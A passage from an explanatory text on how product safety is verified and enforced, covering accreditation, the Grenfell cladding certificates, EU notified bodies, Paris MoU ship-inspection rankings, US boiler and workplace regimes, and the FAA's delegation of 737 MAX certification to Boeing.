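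Re-inspection seems the most useful addition to such a scheme because it can expose careless auditors as well as corrupt ones, though it depends on the honesty of whoever repeats the readings. Gujarat's engineering colleges had no commercial interest in the plants they visited, since their certification covered a different class of plant. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they were checking.

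## Accreditation: who checks the certifiers

The regulator in Gujarat used engineering colleges to check its auditors, but nobody checked the colleges. In most countries, an accreditation body checks laboratories and certification bodies. Britain's is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), a not-for-profit company. For years it accredited a laboratory and a certifier whose reports and certificates helped manufacturers sell combustible wall materials. Some of those materials went onto Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people on 14 June 2017.

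### How accreditation works

The international standard for accreditation bodies is ISO/IEC 17011. A laboratory that wants accreditation for kettle tests would go through these steps.

1. Application: the laboratory lists the tests it wants to cover, and the accreditor makes sure it has assessors who understand them.
2. Document review: the assessors read the laboratory's procedures, training records and internal audits.
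3. Witnessed assessment: they visit and watch staff carry out tests. If the applicant is a certifier, they go with its auditors to a client's factory.
4. Correction: the laboratory fixes any failures to meet the standard, and the assessors check the results.
5. Decision and scope: people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation. The accreditor then publishes a schedule of the exact activities it covers, so a laboratory accredited to test kettles may have no accreditation for burning wall panels.
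6. Surveillance: the assessors return at intervals. UKAS visits every year, and its policy is to examine each activity at least once in four years, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024).
7. Suspension or withdrawal: if the laboratory no longer meets the standard, the accreditor can remove some or all of its accreditation.

The assessors see only a sample of the laboratory's work, so they depend on the laboratory to audit itself, keep honest records and report its own serious mistakes.

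The accreditor applies a different standard to each kind of organisation.

| Standard | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | A laboratory that pulls on kettle handles |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | A company that examines cartons of kettles at a port |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A body that certifies the kettle |
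| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A body that audits how the factory handles complaints |

### One national accreditor or several

EU Regulation 765/2008 allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which must not make a profit or compete with other accreditors. A laboratory must normally apply to its own country's body. The United States has several accreditors that compete for clients, including ANAB and the International Accreditation Service. Competition may keep fees and waiting times down, but it also lets a laboratory look for a lenient accreditor.

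When a country has only one accreditor, certifiers can't shop around for a lenient one, but the accreditor may still depend on their fees. UKAS became Britain's sole national accreditor under an EU regulation, and most of its income comes from fees paid by the organisations it accredits.

Accreditors check one another through peer evaluation. A team from other accreditors reads an accreditor's files and watches its assessors at work. An accreditor that passes can join a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. As Kuch and Kirmes explain, this spares exporters from repeating the same costly assessments in every country where they sell.

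Two international bodies used to run these arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) dealt mainly with laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) with certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* describes a body with participants from 142 countries and one recognition arrangement in place of the previous two. The International Accreditation Service, one of the competing American accreditors, announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unites International Bodies* (2026) that it had signed the arrangement.

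### Who checks the accreditors?

If a certifier's word is not enough without an accreditor, the accreditor's word does not seem enough either. Other accreditors check its work, often through a regional group, but that group needs checking too. The Inter-American Accreditation Cooperation's *International Recognition* explains that such a group needs formal recognition from Global ACI. No accreditor sits above Global ACI, and its members include the accreditors whose work it recognises. The chain of checkers therefore either ends at a body that everyone trusts without a further check or leads back to the accreditors themselves.

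Checking can work despite this regress because no checker has to be infallible. Under the rule *c* < *p* × *L*, a checker only has to raise *p*, the chance that someone discovers a breach. Suppose a laboratory, a certifier and an accreditor each have a 50% chance of noticing a faulty product. If they look at different evidence, all three miss the fault 12.5% of the time. If they all read the same misleading file, they may all miss it half the time, and a fourth reader of that file would not help.

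Another layer of checking is therefore useful only if it uses evidence that the layers below do not control. Peer evaluators can get such evidence by watching assessors at work, but they may share the habits of the accreditor they are evaluating, and they know that it may later evaluate them. Public officials have less commercial interest in the result. Another option is to ignore the paperwork and measure how often certified products turn out to be unsafe.

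### The certificates behind Grenfell's cladding

Grenfell Tower's outer panels, Reynobond 55 PE, had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold them in Britain with a 2008 certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a certification body. In April 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor to support their use on the tower.

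The certificate stated that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface, a fire rating that government guidance accepted for the outside of tall buildings. Installers could rivet the panels flat or, as at Grenfell, hang them on rails as folded cassettes. The BBA never asked for fire tests of the cassettes and had no evidence that panels with an ordinary polyethylene core met Class 0. The BBA reviewed the certificate between 2013 and 2015. Arconic did not answer its requests for information, but the BBA kept the certificate in force.

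The BBA checked K15 even less thoroughly. K15 is an insulation board made by Kingspan, and a small amount of it was on the tower. The BBA issued a certificate for it in 2008 without assessing how Kingspan made the board or how it behaved in a fire. The certificate used Kingspan's own wording on fire performance and advised designers to consult Kingspan about buildings over 18 metres tall. Another certifier, Local Authority Building Control, adopted the manufacturers' claims about K15 and Celotex RS5000, the tower's main insulation.

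Celotex had its insulation tested at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory that went private in 1997. The tests followed BS 8414, a British standard for burning a full-scale section of wall. The first wall failed in February 2014. The second, tested in May, contained extra boards of magnesium oxide, which resists fire, but BRE's report did not mention them. BRE had never trained the manager of its test hall in impartiality. The Inquiry found that he knew about the boards and had advised Celotex, after the first failure, on how to improve the wall. He denied giving this advice.

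The Inquiry accepted that dishonest manufacturers had deceived both certifiers, but held that they could not have deceived the BBA if its checks had been rigorous. It traced the BBA's failures to the conflict between attracting customers and investigating their products, and thought the same conflict had probably affected other certificates.

### What UKAS missed

UKAS accredited the BBA as a product certifier and BRE as a testing laboratory. UKAS's own policy was to assess each of the BBA's 13 product categories every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it assessed the walls and cladding category only once, in 2009. It planned to watch a BS 8414 test at BRE every year from 2011 to 2016 but did so only in 2016, and there are no records of it watching any from 2008 to 2010.

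UKAS also had difficulty judging the work it did look at. The BBA's contract with Arconic listed subjects such as "behaviour under fire" without describing how staff should assess them, so an assessor could confirm that the BBA had covered a subject but not that it had assessed it properly.

In 2012 UKAS assessors criticised BRE's internal audits and threatened not to renew its accreditation. BRE improved enough to keep it, but similar weaknesses returned in 2014 and 2015, and UKAS never made BRE find the underlying cause. The BBA learned in 2014 that its K15 certificate contained a serious error about fire performance, but it neither told UKAS nor recorded the error where an assessor could find it.

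By the time of its visits after the fire, UKAS knew which certificate to examine. Its lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012. In July 2017 the assessors required only two changes to the Reynobond certificate, both of which the BBA had already arranged to make. One was to correct what it said about buildings over 18 metres and remove a picture of a tall building from the cover, and the other was to update the manufacturer's name. The assessors did not notice that the fire test certificates covered only riveted panels.

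In 2021 another UKAS assessor found continuing weaknesses in BRE's records and audits, and warned that repeating them might justify suspension. After BRE objected, UKAS replaced his report with a milder one without consulting him, and later withdrew the milder one too. He assessed BRE again that summer and made many adverse findings.

The Inquiry found that UKAS had relied too much on trust and should have been more sceptical. It also pointed out that UKAS had no enforcement powers. The most it could do was suspend or withdraw accreditation, and a certifier could choose to operate without it. For many years BRE was the only British organisation able to run BS 8414 tests, so suspending its accreditation would have stopped them nationwide. That may have made the threat of suspension less credible.

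Peer evaluation did not solve these problems. UKAS belonged to the international recognition arrangements throughout this period but still failed to follow its own assessment schedule. It has since accepted that its systems needed improvement. Its standard terms now exempt fraud and risks to health and safety from its duty of confidentiality. After the Inquiry reported, UKAS said that it had already built the lessons of Grenfell into its assessments.

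### What the government has changed

Public officials did little better. In 2001 the government had BRE test a wall with panels like Grenfell's, and the results were alarming. The government did not publish them or warn the construction industry, and it left Class 0 in its guidance until after the fire. The Inquiry found that nobody in the responsible department had the job of monitoring whether the whole system worked.

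The government has since changed the building regulations and guidance, and in December 2018 it banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall in England. The ban makes the design of a tall building depend less on a certifier reading a fire test correctly, though someone still has to establish that a material does not burn.

Peninsula's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report calls for building regulation reform* describes the Inquiry's further proposal for a single independent regulator to take over responsibilities then divided among many bodies. The Inquiry also wanted this regulator to assess construction products and issue certificates itself. In February 2025 the government accepted the idea of a single regulator but rejected giving it this certification role, because that would create a conflict of interest. Under that plan private certifiers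 keep their role, so the question of who checks them remains.

### Europe re-examines its notified bodies

After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU relied more on public authorities to check notified bodies. Each member state had previously designated and supervised its own, with little outside scrutiny. From January 2013, experts from the Commission and other countries joined the assessments. According to the European Commission's *PIP Action Plan*, 25 voluntary joint assessments took place in 23 countries before November 2014, and a 2013 regulation made such assessments compulsory.

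A new Medical Device Regulation in 2017 then required every notified body to apply again. The national authority writes a preliminary report, and a joint team, normally of three experts, also assesses the applicant. An expert from another country has less reason than a national official to protect a local company. The joint teams therefore have an advantage over UKAS, which used a former BBA employee to assess the BBA.

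According to *Overview of NBs at each stage of the process* (2020), 44 of the 49 non-Turkish bodies designated under the old rules had applied for designation under the new ones by 7 December 2020, less than six months before the new rules took effect. Joint teams had completed visits to 42 applicants, including some new ones, but only 18 had received a designation. Most of the others were still correcting problems or waiting for a decision.

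The number of notified bodies later recovered. By February 2026, 52 could assess devices under the regulation, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). They had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. The difference only roughly indicates the size of the queue. It includes applications that notified bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew, which makes the queue look longer, but one application can lead to several certificates, which makes it look shorter.

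Approval is still slow. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system together with a product, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. On average, manufacturers accounted for more than half of that time, so the shortage of notified bodies explains only part of the delay.

The EU extended its transition periods several times to avoid device shortages. Many devices could therefore stay on sale under certificates from the old system, whose weaknesses had led to the reform. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the new rules accompanied a proposal to simplify them. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges.

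Joint assessment gave governments a power that UKAS lacked to keep weak certifiers out. The Commission considers the assessments useful because authorities now interpret the rules more consistently. But consistent interpretation does not necessarily make devices safer, and the number of designations cannot show whether certifiers have become better at finding dangerous devices.

### Ranking certifiers by their ships

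Shipping has a more direct way to check certifiers. Private bodies called classification societies survey ships and issue many of the safety certificates that international law requires, on behalf of the countries where the ships are registered. Shipowners choose and pay these societies. But government inspectors can board a ship in port and check its condition themselves.

Twenty-six European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025 and 688 detentions, in which inspectors kept a ship in port because of serious defects. A detention counts against a classification society only if the inspector holds the society responsible for at least one of those defects, for instance because its surveyor should have noticed a badly corroded hull.

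The ranking compares each society's detentions over three years with two limits:

upper limit = *Np* + 0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

lower limit = *Np* − 0.5 − *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

Here *N* is the number of inspections of ships with the society's certificates, and *p* is the permitted detention rate, 2%. The square root measures how much the number of detentions would vary by chance, and *z* is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% certainty. The 0.5 adjusts for detentions being whole numbers. A society with more detentions than the upper limit ranks as low-performing, one with fewer than the lower limit ranks as high-performing, and the rest rank as medium.

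The American Bureau of Shipping had 6,270 inspections, so a 2% rate would mean about 125 detentions. The square-root term is about 11.1, which gives 18.2 when multiplied by 1.645, so the limits are about 107 and 144. The society had only five detentions and easily ranked as high-performing. The table compares it with three smaller societies, using figures from Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026).

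| Society | Inspections | Detentions | Lower and upper limits | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 107 and 144 | High |
| Polish Register of Shipping | 559 | 3 | 5 and 17 | High |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 5 and 17 | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 1 and 10 | Low |

The rank is part of each ship's risk profile, which inspectors use to select ships. An owner who chooses a lenient society can therefore expect more attention in port, which makes lenient societies less attractive. Societies care about their rank too, and the Polish Register advertised its place in the top category in *PRS once again among the highest-ranked recognized organizations in the Paris MoU*.

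The 2% yardstick is generous, since the average rate in 2025 was 0.43%. Registro Italiano Navale, an Italian society with 25 detentions, could have had more than four times as many detentions and still ranked as high-performing. A new method will replace the formula on 6 July 2027. According to Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation*, a society will rank as high-performing only if its detention rate is below the overall average, and as low-performing if its rate is at least twice the average.

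The new method is stricter but may be more sensitive to luck. The societies in the current table have a combined rate of about 0.41%, and the Polish Register's three detentions give it a rate of 0.54%. Under the new method it would drop to medium, but one fewer detention would return it to the top category. Its actual result may differ, because inspectors will link each serious defect to the society that issued the relevant certificate instead of deciding whether the society was at fault. Societies with few inspections will have separate criteria.

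A society may rank well because its surveyors are careful or because owners who maintain their ships well prefer it, just as safer factories may be more likely to seek a certificate. The reason matters little for choosing which ships to inspect. But a society would need to compare similar ships to find out whether its surveys prevent defects.

Measuring outcomes is still the best of the three answers to the regress, because a classification society cannot raise its rank by improving its paperwork. Port inspectors can make mistakes too, but they work for many governments, and the Paris MoU publishes the result for each ship, so outsiders can look for odd patterns.

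The method works only if failures are frequent and visible enough to count. Inspectors detain about one ship in 24, while fires like Grenfell's are far too rare to rank the certifiers of cladding. A regulator could instead buy certified panels, burn them and publish how often each certifier's products failed. Even in shipping, inspectors miss some vessels. The Paris MoU warns that potentially substandard ships pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port where an inspector could board them.

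## Who can stop an unsafe product: safety regimes compared

Enforcement is the power to attach a consequence to a finding. A port inspector and a classification society's surveyor can both verify that a ship's hull is badly corroded, but only the inspector can keep the ship in port. The surveyor can get the society to withdraw its certificate.

In the rule *c* < *p* × *L*, verification raises *p*, the chance that someone discovers a breach, and enforcement determines *L*, what the firm then loses. The firm can face this loss before a sale, if the law bars a product until it passes a check, or afterwards, through a fine, a recall or a lost contract. The timing determines who suffers from an official's delay, because the maker loses sales while an application is pending, but customers go on using the product while a recall is being decided.

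The table compares five regimes. A "pass" is whatever certificate, mark or declaration the product needs.

| Regime | Who writes the requirement | Who checks | Who recognises the checker | What is barred without a pass | Who can withdraw the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US boilers | ASME committees; states adopt their code | Inspectors who work for insurers or the state | The National Board and the states | Running the boiler | The state |
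| US workplace electrical equipment | Private standards bodies | Private laboratories | OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency | Using the equipment at work | The laboratory |
| US children's products | Congress and the CPSC, partly by adopting private standards | Private laboratories | The CPSC, after accreditation | Importing or selling the product | The maker issues it, but the CPSC can act against the product |
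| Self-declared CE-marked goods | EU legislators; CEN and CENELEC add detail | The maker, then officials who sample goods on sale | Nobody recognises the maker | Selling the product | The maker issues it, but national authorities can order the product off sale |
| US aircraft | The FAA, the federal aviation regulator | FAA staff and the manufacturer's own staff | The FAA | Flying the aircraft | The FAA |

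### Boilers and the insurers who inspect them

In 1865 a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened a year later. It sold insurance and sent inspectors to examine boilers, and according to Design World those inspectors set high standards for boiler construction.

An insurer fails the strict test of independence in premise 4 because it has a stake in the result, but that stake gives it a reason to inspect accurately. Suppose a boiler has a 1% chance of exploding in a given year and an explosion would cost the insurer $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000. If a $500 inspection leads to repairs that halve the risk, the insurer saves $5,000 in expected claims. An auditor in Gujarat could keep a client by recording a false reading, but an insurer that passes a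 cracked boiler may have to pay for the explosion. The insurer can also enforce its findings by refusing cover until the owner makes the repairs.

Owners could still operate boilers without insurance, though, and explosions continued. Engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1880. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 explosions in the United States that year, when consistent guidelines and inspections were virtually nonexistent. In 1905 an explosion at the Grover Shoe Factory in Massachusetts killed 58 people, and the state soon introduced boiler rules. ASME dates the idea for its own Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code to 1911. Volunteer committees still write the code.

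Most states have since made the code law for boilers. The details vary, but a new boiler typically goes through these steps.

1. ASME authorises the manufacturer to put its mark on boilers that meet the code.
2. An inspector checks the boiler during manufacture. The inspector usually works for an insurer or another inspection company and holds a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of the chief inspectors of states and Canadian provinces.
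3. A state official or an insurer's inspector examines the boiler after installation and again at intervals.
4. The state issues a certificate, and the owner may not run the boiler without it.

Boilers now kill far fewer people than they did in the nineteenth century. An undated tally from ICW Group, an insurer, lists 127 deaths in 23,338 boiler and pressure vessel accidents. The accident count is not comparable with the 159 explosions of 1880 because it includes much smaller failures. Even modern figures are hard to compare over time. *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997), from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, analyses only five years of data because the Board had changed its reporting form to make the figures more accurate.

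The code and the inspections account for only part of the decline. Manufacturers replaced riveted iron with welded steel and added devices that shut off the burner when the water runs low. Factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, so fewer workers stood near a boiler. Insurers had also been inspecting boilers for almost half a century before the ASME code.

In ICW's tally, unfired pressure vessels, such as compressed-air tanks, killed 64 people, more than any type of boiler. The law has covered these vessels less consistently than boilers. Argonne National Laboratory's *Compilation of Pressure-Related Incident Summaries* (2016) includes an appeal by the head of the US Chemical Safety Board for states to adopt ASME's pressure vessel code. Weaker rules may have contributed to the deaths, but there may also be more tanks than boilers. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry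 describes a pressure vessel explosion at a St. Louis box factory in 2017 that killed three people.

ICW attributes 83% of accidents to human oversight or lack of knowledge, including poor maintenance and faulty repairs. A design code does little for a boiler whose owner neglects it for ten years. Repeat inspections can catch some of that neglect, and they are enforceable because the owner needs the state's certificate to keep the boiler running.

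### Two American schemes that rely on private laboratories

OSHA requires most electrical equipment in American workplaces to have approval from a laboratory it recognises, such as UL. The laboratory tests a sample, lets the manufacturer use its mark and visits the factory from time to time to check that production still matches the sample. OSHA audits the laboratories and can revoke their recognition.

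If an OSHA inspector finds a machine without a laboratory's mark, the agency penalises the employer who uses it but cannot make the manufacturer recall it. The risk of a penalty gives every employer a reason to refuse unmarked equipment, including equipment from foreign manufacturers that American officials could not easily fine. The rule applies only in workplaces, so it covers a kettle in an office kitchen but not one at home. Many retailers still ask for a laboratory's mark on household appliances.

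Children's products must be tested before sale. After a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint, Congress passed a law in 2008 that requires makers and importers to send samples to an accredited laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify if the CPSC is satisfied that managers cannot influence its results.

The maker or importer then issues a Children's Product Certificate. ISO and IEC would call this a self-declaration rather than a certificate because the supplier signs it, although a third party's test supports it. The maker still chooses and pays the laboratory, so the scheme shares some weaknesses with Gujarat's old audit market.

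Under the ban on sale, officials who find a shipment of toys without valid test results can stop it at the port, before the toys reach children. This can spare the CPSC a recall dispute like the one over Balbali's travel kettle.

### CE-marked goods after they reach the shops

For most household goods in the EU, the maker's declaration is the only check before sale, so enforcement depends on market surveillance. National officials visit shops and warehouses, search online marketplaces, buy samples for testing and demand the maker's technical file. If a product is dangerous, they can order the maker to correct it. They can also order a withdrawal, which removes stock from the supply chain, or a recall, which gets products back from customers.

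National authorities use Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system, to warn each other about unsafe products. They issued 4,137 alerts in 2024. Like counts of recall notices, alert counts do not show what share of products are non-compliant, and they rise when officials look harder for unsafe products.

The alerts strengthen deterrence by increasing *L*. Suppose a maker earns €1 million a year in each of ten countries. It loses a tenth of that income if only the country that found the fault acts, but all of it if all ten act on the alert, so the same low chance of discovery deters ten times as much. The threat is weaker against a seller outside the EU that can close one online shop and open another under a new name.

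### How Boeing employees certified a Boeing aircraft

Few regulators have stronger powers over a product than the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airliner needs two main approvals from the FAA. A type certificate approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA can also ground aircraft already in service.

The FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work for more than 50 years, and most other aviation regulators do the same. These employees know the aircraft well, and the agency has too few engineers to examine everything itself. In 2005 it set up the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

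1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a plan for showing that the design meets the regulations.
2. The FAA decides which parts of the plan its own engineers will judge and which it will delegate. It is supposed to keep the new and safety-critical features.
3. The manufacturer's designers produce the analyses and tests.
4. For a delegated part, an employee of the manufacturer decides on the FAA's behalf whether the evidence shows compliance. These employees are known as designees.
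5. The FAA reviews some of the designees' work and issues the type certificate.

Boeing applied in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Because the application was to amend the old certificate, the review covered only the changes and whatever they affected. The FAA approved the design in March 2017.

The FAA delegated most of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, states that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA unit. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's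 *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by aviation regulators from around the world. There were about 60 Boeing staff for each FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work.

### The warnings stayed inside Boeing

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The software relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when there was no need.

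Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser further. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

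Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could handle. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, long enough for the stabiliser to move more than twice as far, and had described the result as catastrophic.

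Four designees knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a designee had agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015 a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a designee raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not resolve these concerns, and the FAA did not hear of them.

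The designees had found the main weaknesses at least two years before the first crash, but their findings did not reach anyone outside Boeing who could act on them. Some of their silence broke no rule, because the FAA did not require designees to report such concerns. Boeing also instructed them in its procedures to try to settle a problem inside the ODA unit before taking it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the designees who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

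On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. China, the EU and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

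### Did delegation fail, or supervision of it?

The official reviews agree on much of what happened but disagree about the remedy. The *Official Report of the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process* (2020) gives the most favourable account. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, called the system effective and warned against dismantling delegation. It also noted that the FAA had kept responsibility for approving the flight control system, including MCAS, for several years before delegating it. Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* quotes the committee calling delegation "an appropriate and effective tool".

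The safety record offers some support. Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, while the FAA was delegating heavily. But those figures exclude both MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. The committee also described its work as collaborative and said its job was not to find fault.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a middle position, that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved. The FAA was not sufficiently involved with MCAS. Boeing had spread its description of the system across several documents and had not updated some of them after the redesign, and important safety analyses reached the FAA too late to influence the design. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer.

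The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both excessive delegation and poor supervision. It also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, which a ban on delegation would not have prevented. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also concluded that the ODA structure did not make designees independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the OIG's recommendations, and two remain open.

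The FAA's supervision clearly failed. It left too few engineers to oversee too many designees, and it should have kept control of the safety documents for a new and powerful system instead of delegating them. Its earlier attempts at discipline had also been weak. A 2015 settlement over Boeing's conduct allowed the FAA to seek up to $24 million in further penalties, a small sum compared with the $22 billion order that Lion Air alone had placed with Boeing in 2011. By June 2019 the agency had not sought them, although the Washington Post reported that Boeing had missed some of its obligations.

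But delegation made the weak supervision more dangerous. The FAA depended on Boeing employees to tell it what to examine, and Boeing wanted to avoid delay and extra pilot training. The FAA calls the ODA unit an independent group within Boeing, but in ISO/IEC's terms its members look more like a first party, since Boeing controls their pay and careers. Delegation can probably work for familiar parts that FAA engineers could check quickly if they had doubts, but it is a poor choice for a new system that only the manufacturer understands.

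Moving the work to government would not have been enough either. FAA engineers who read the same incomplete files could also have approved MCAS. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that, during the MAX's recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions. Government inspectors also need evidence prepared by someone other than the company.

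### What the FAA withdrew and gave back

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. FAA inspectors issued them instead. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. The agency could adjust this penalty without grounding every aircraft. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Boeing could raise production again.

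The FAA also gradually restored Boeing's authority to issue the certificates. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks for some aircraft (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA found that production quality was comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. It restored Boeing's authority for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

Like the repeated readings in Gujarat, the alternating weeks let the regulator compare a checker who has a stake in the result with one who does not. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its staff had strong reason to be careful. Eight months of similar results are good evidence about common production faults, but weaker evidence about rare ones or about how Boeing's staff will behave once the comparison ends.

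The restored power also has little to do with MCAS. Airways explains that an airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft and does not affect the approval of its design. An inspector who checked whether each MAX matched its approved design would have passed MCAS every time, because the flaw was in the design itself. But that inspector could have found that an alert in the approved design, meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work on most MAX aircraft. A designee knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with this fault and did not tell the FAA.

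For designs, the change is clearer in the approval of a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August 2026 after a review of almost a decade. FAA (2026) reports that the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other new or critical features. The agency also required changes to the flight-control software, the pilots' alerts and the engine anti-ice system. Boeing could not sell the aircraft until the FAA was satisfied, so every extra year of review cost the company money. That cost gives a manufacturer a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions, but also to press for approval.

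### What happens when inspectors choose workplaces at random

The effect of any of these regimes is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same boilers or aircraft without the regime. Simply comparing inspected and uninspected firms can even make inspections look harmful. Arnold Ventures, a research funder, describes a federal OSHA programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Those workplaces would have more injuries than others even if the inspections worked well.

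California's regulator avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's publication of the same title, the study compared how each group changed over time, which also removes the effect of lasting differences between workplaces.

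The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. Levine (2012) told Congress that the researchers had found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. A study of this size could miss a small cost to employers, but a large one would probably have shown up.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of factories with and without safety-management certificates, because these employers did not choose to take part. They also did not choose or pay the inspector, who could report violations to an agency with the power to fine. Because the study tests checking and enforcement together, it cannot show how much an inspector without any power would have achieved. It might have been much less, since outside auditors had no detectable effect on accidents or emissions at certified chemical plants.

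The 9% probably understates the total effect of having inspectors, because it measures only the added effect of an actual visit. Employers in the comparison group also knew that an inspector could come, and some may have fixed hazards for that reason.

### When insurers and buyers enforce without the state

The boiler regime seems the best designed of the five. The inspector's employer often pays if the inspector is wrong, and the state can keep an unsafe boiler from running. The aircraft regulator had even more power, but the people who knew the most worked for the company that would lose from a bad finding. The market surveillance authorities that check CE-marked goods are honest enough, but they reach only a small share of products. A standard has force when a violation is likely to be found, the finding reaches someone with the power to act on it, and it costs the firm more than compliance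 would.

Private companies as well as officials can stop an unsafe product. Boiler owners could lose their insurance if they failed a Hartford inspection, decades before most states had boiler laws. Losing a large retailer's orders may hurt a small manufacturer more than a government fine. Insurers and retailers can also act quickly because they need only decline to sign a contract, while a regulator may have to prove its case in court.

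Insurance promotes safety best when the insurer pays for most of the harm. An insurer that must pay when a boiler wrecks its owner's factory has good reason to inspect the boiler. But if victims cannot trace the harm to its source, as when a chimney pollutes a whole city, both the insurer and its client can ignore the danger without having to pay for it. Owners must also have a reason to buy insurance. A bank that lends money for a factory can insist on it, but a firm with few assets and no lender may choose to go uninsured.

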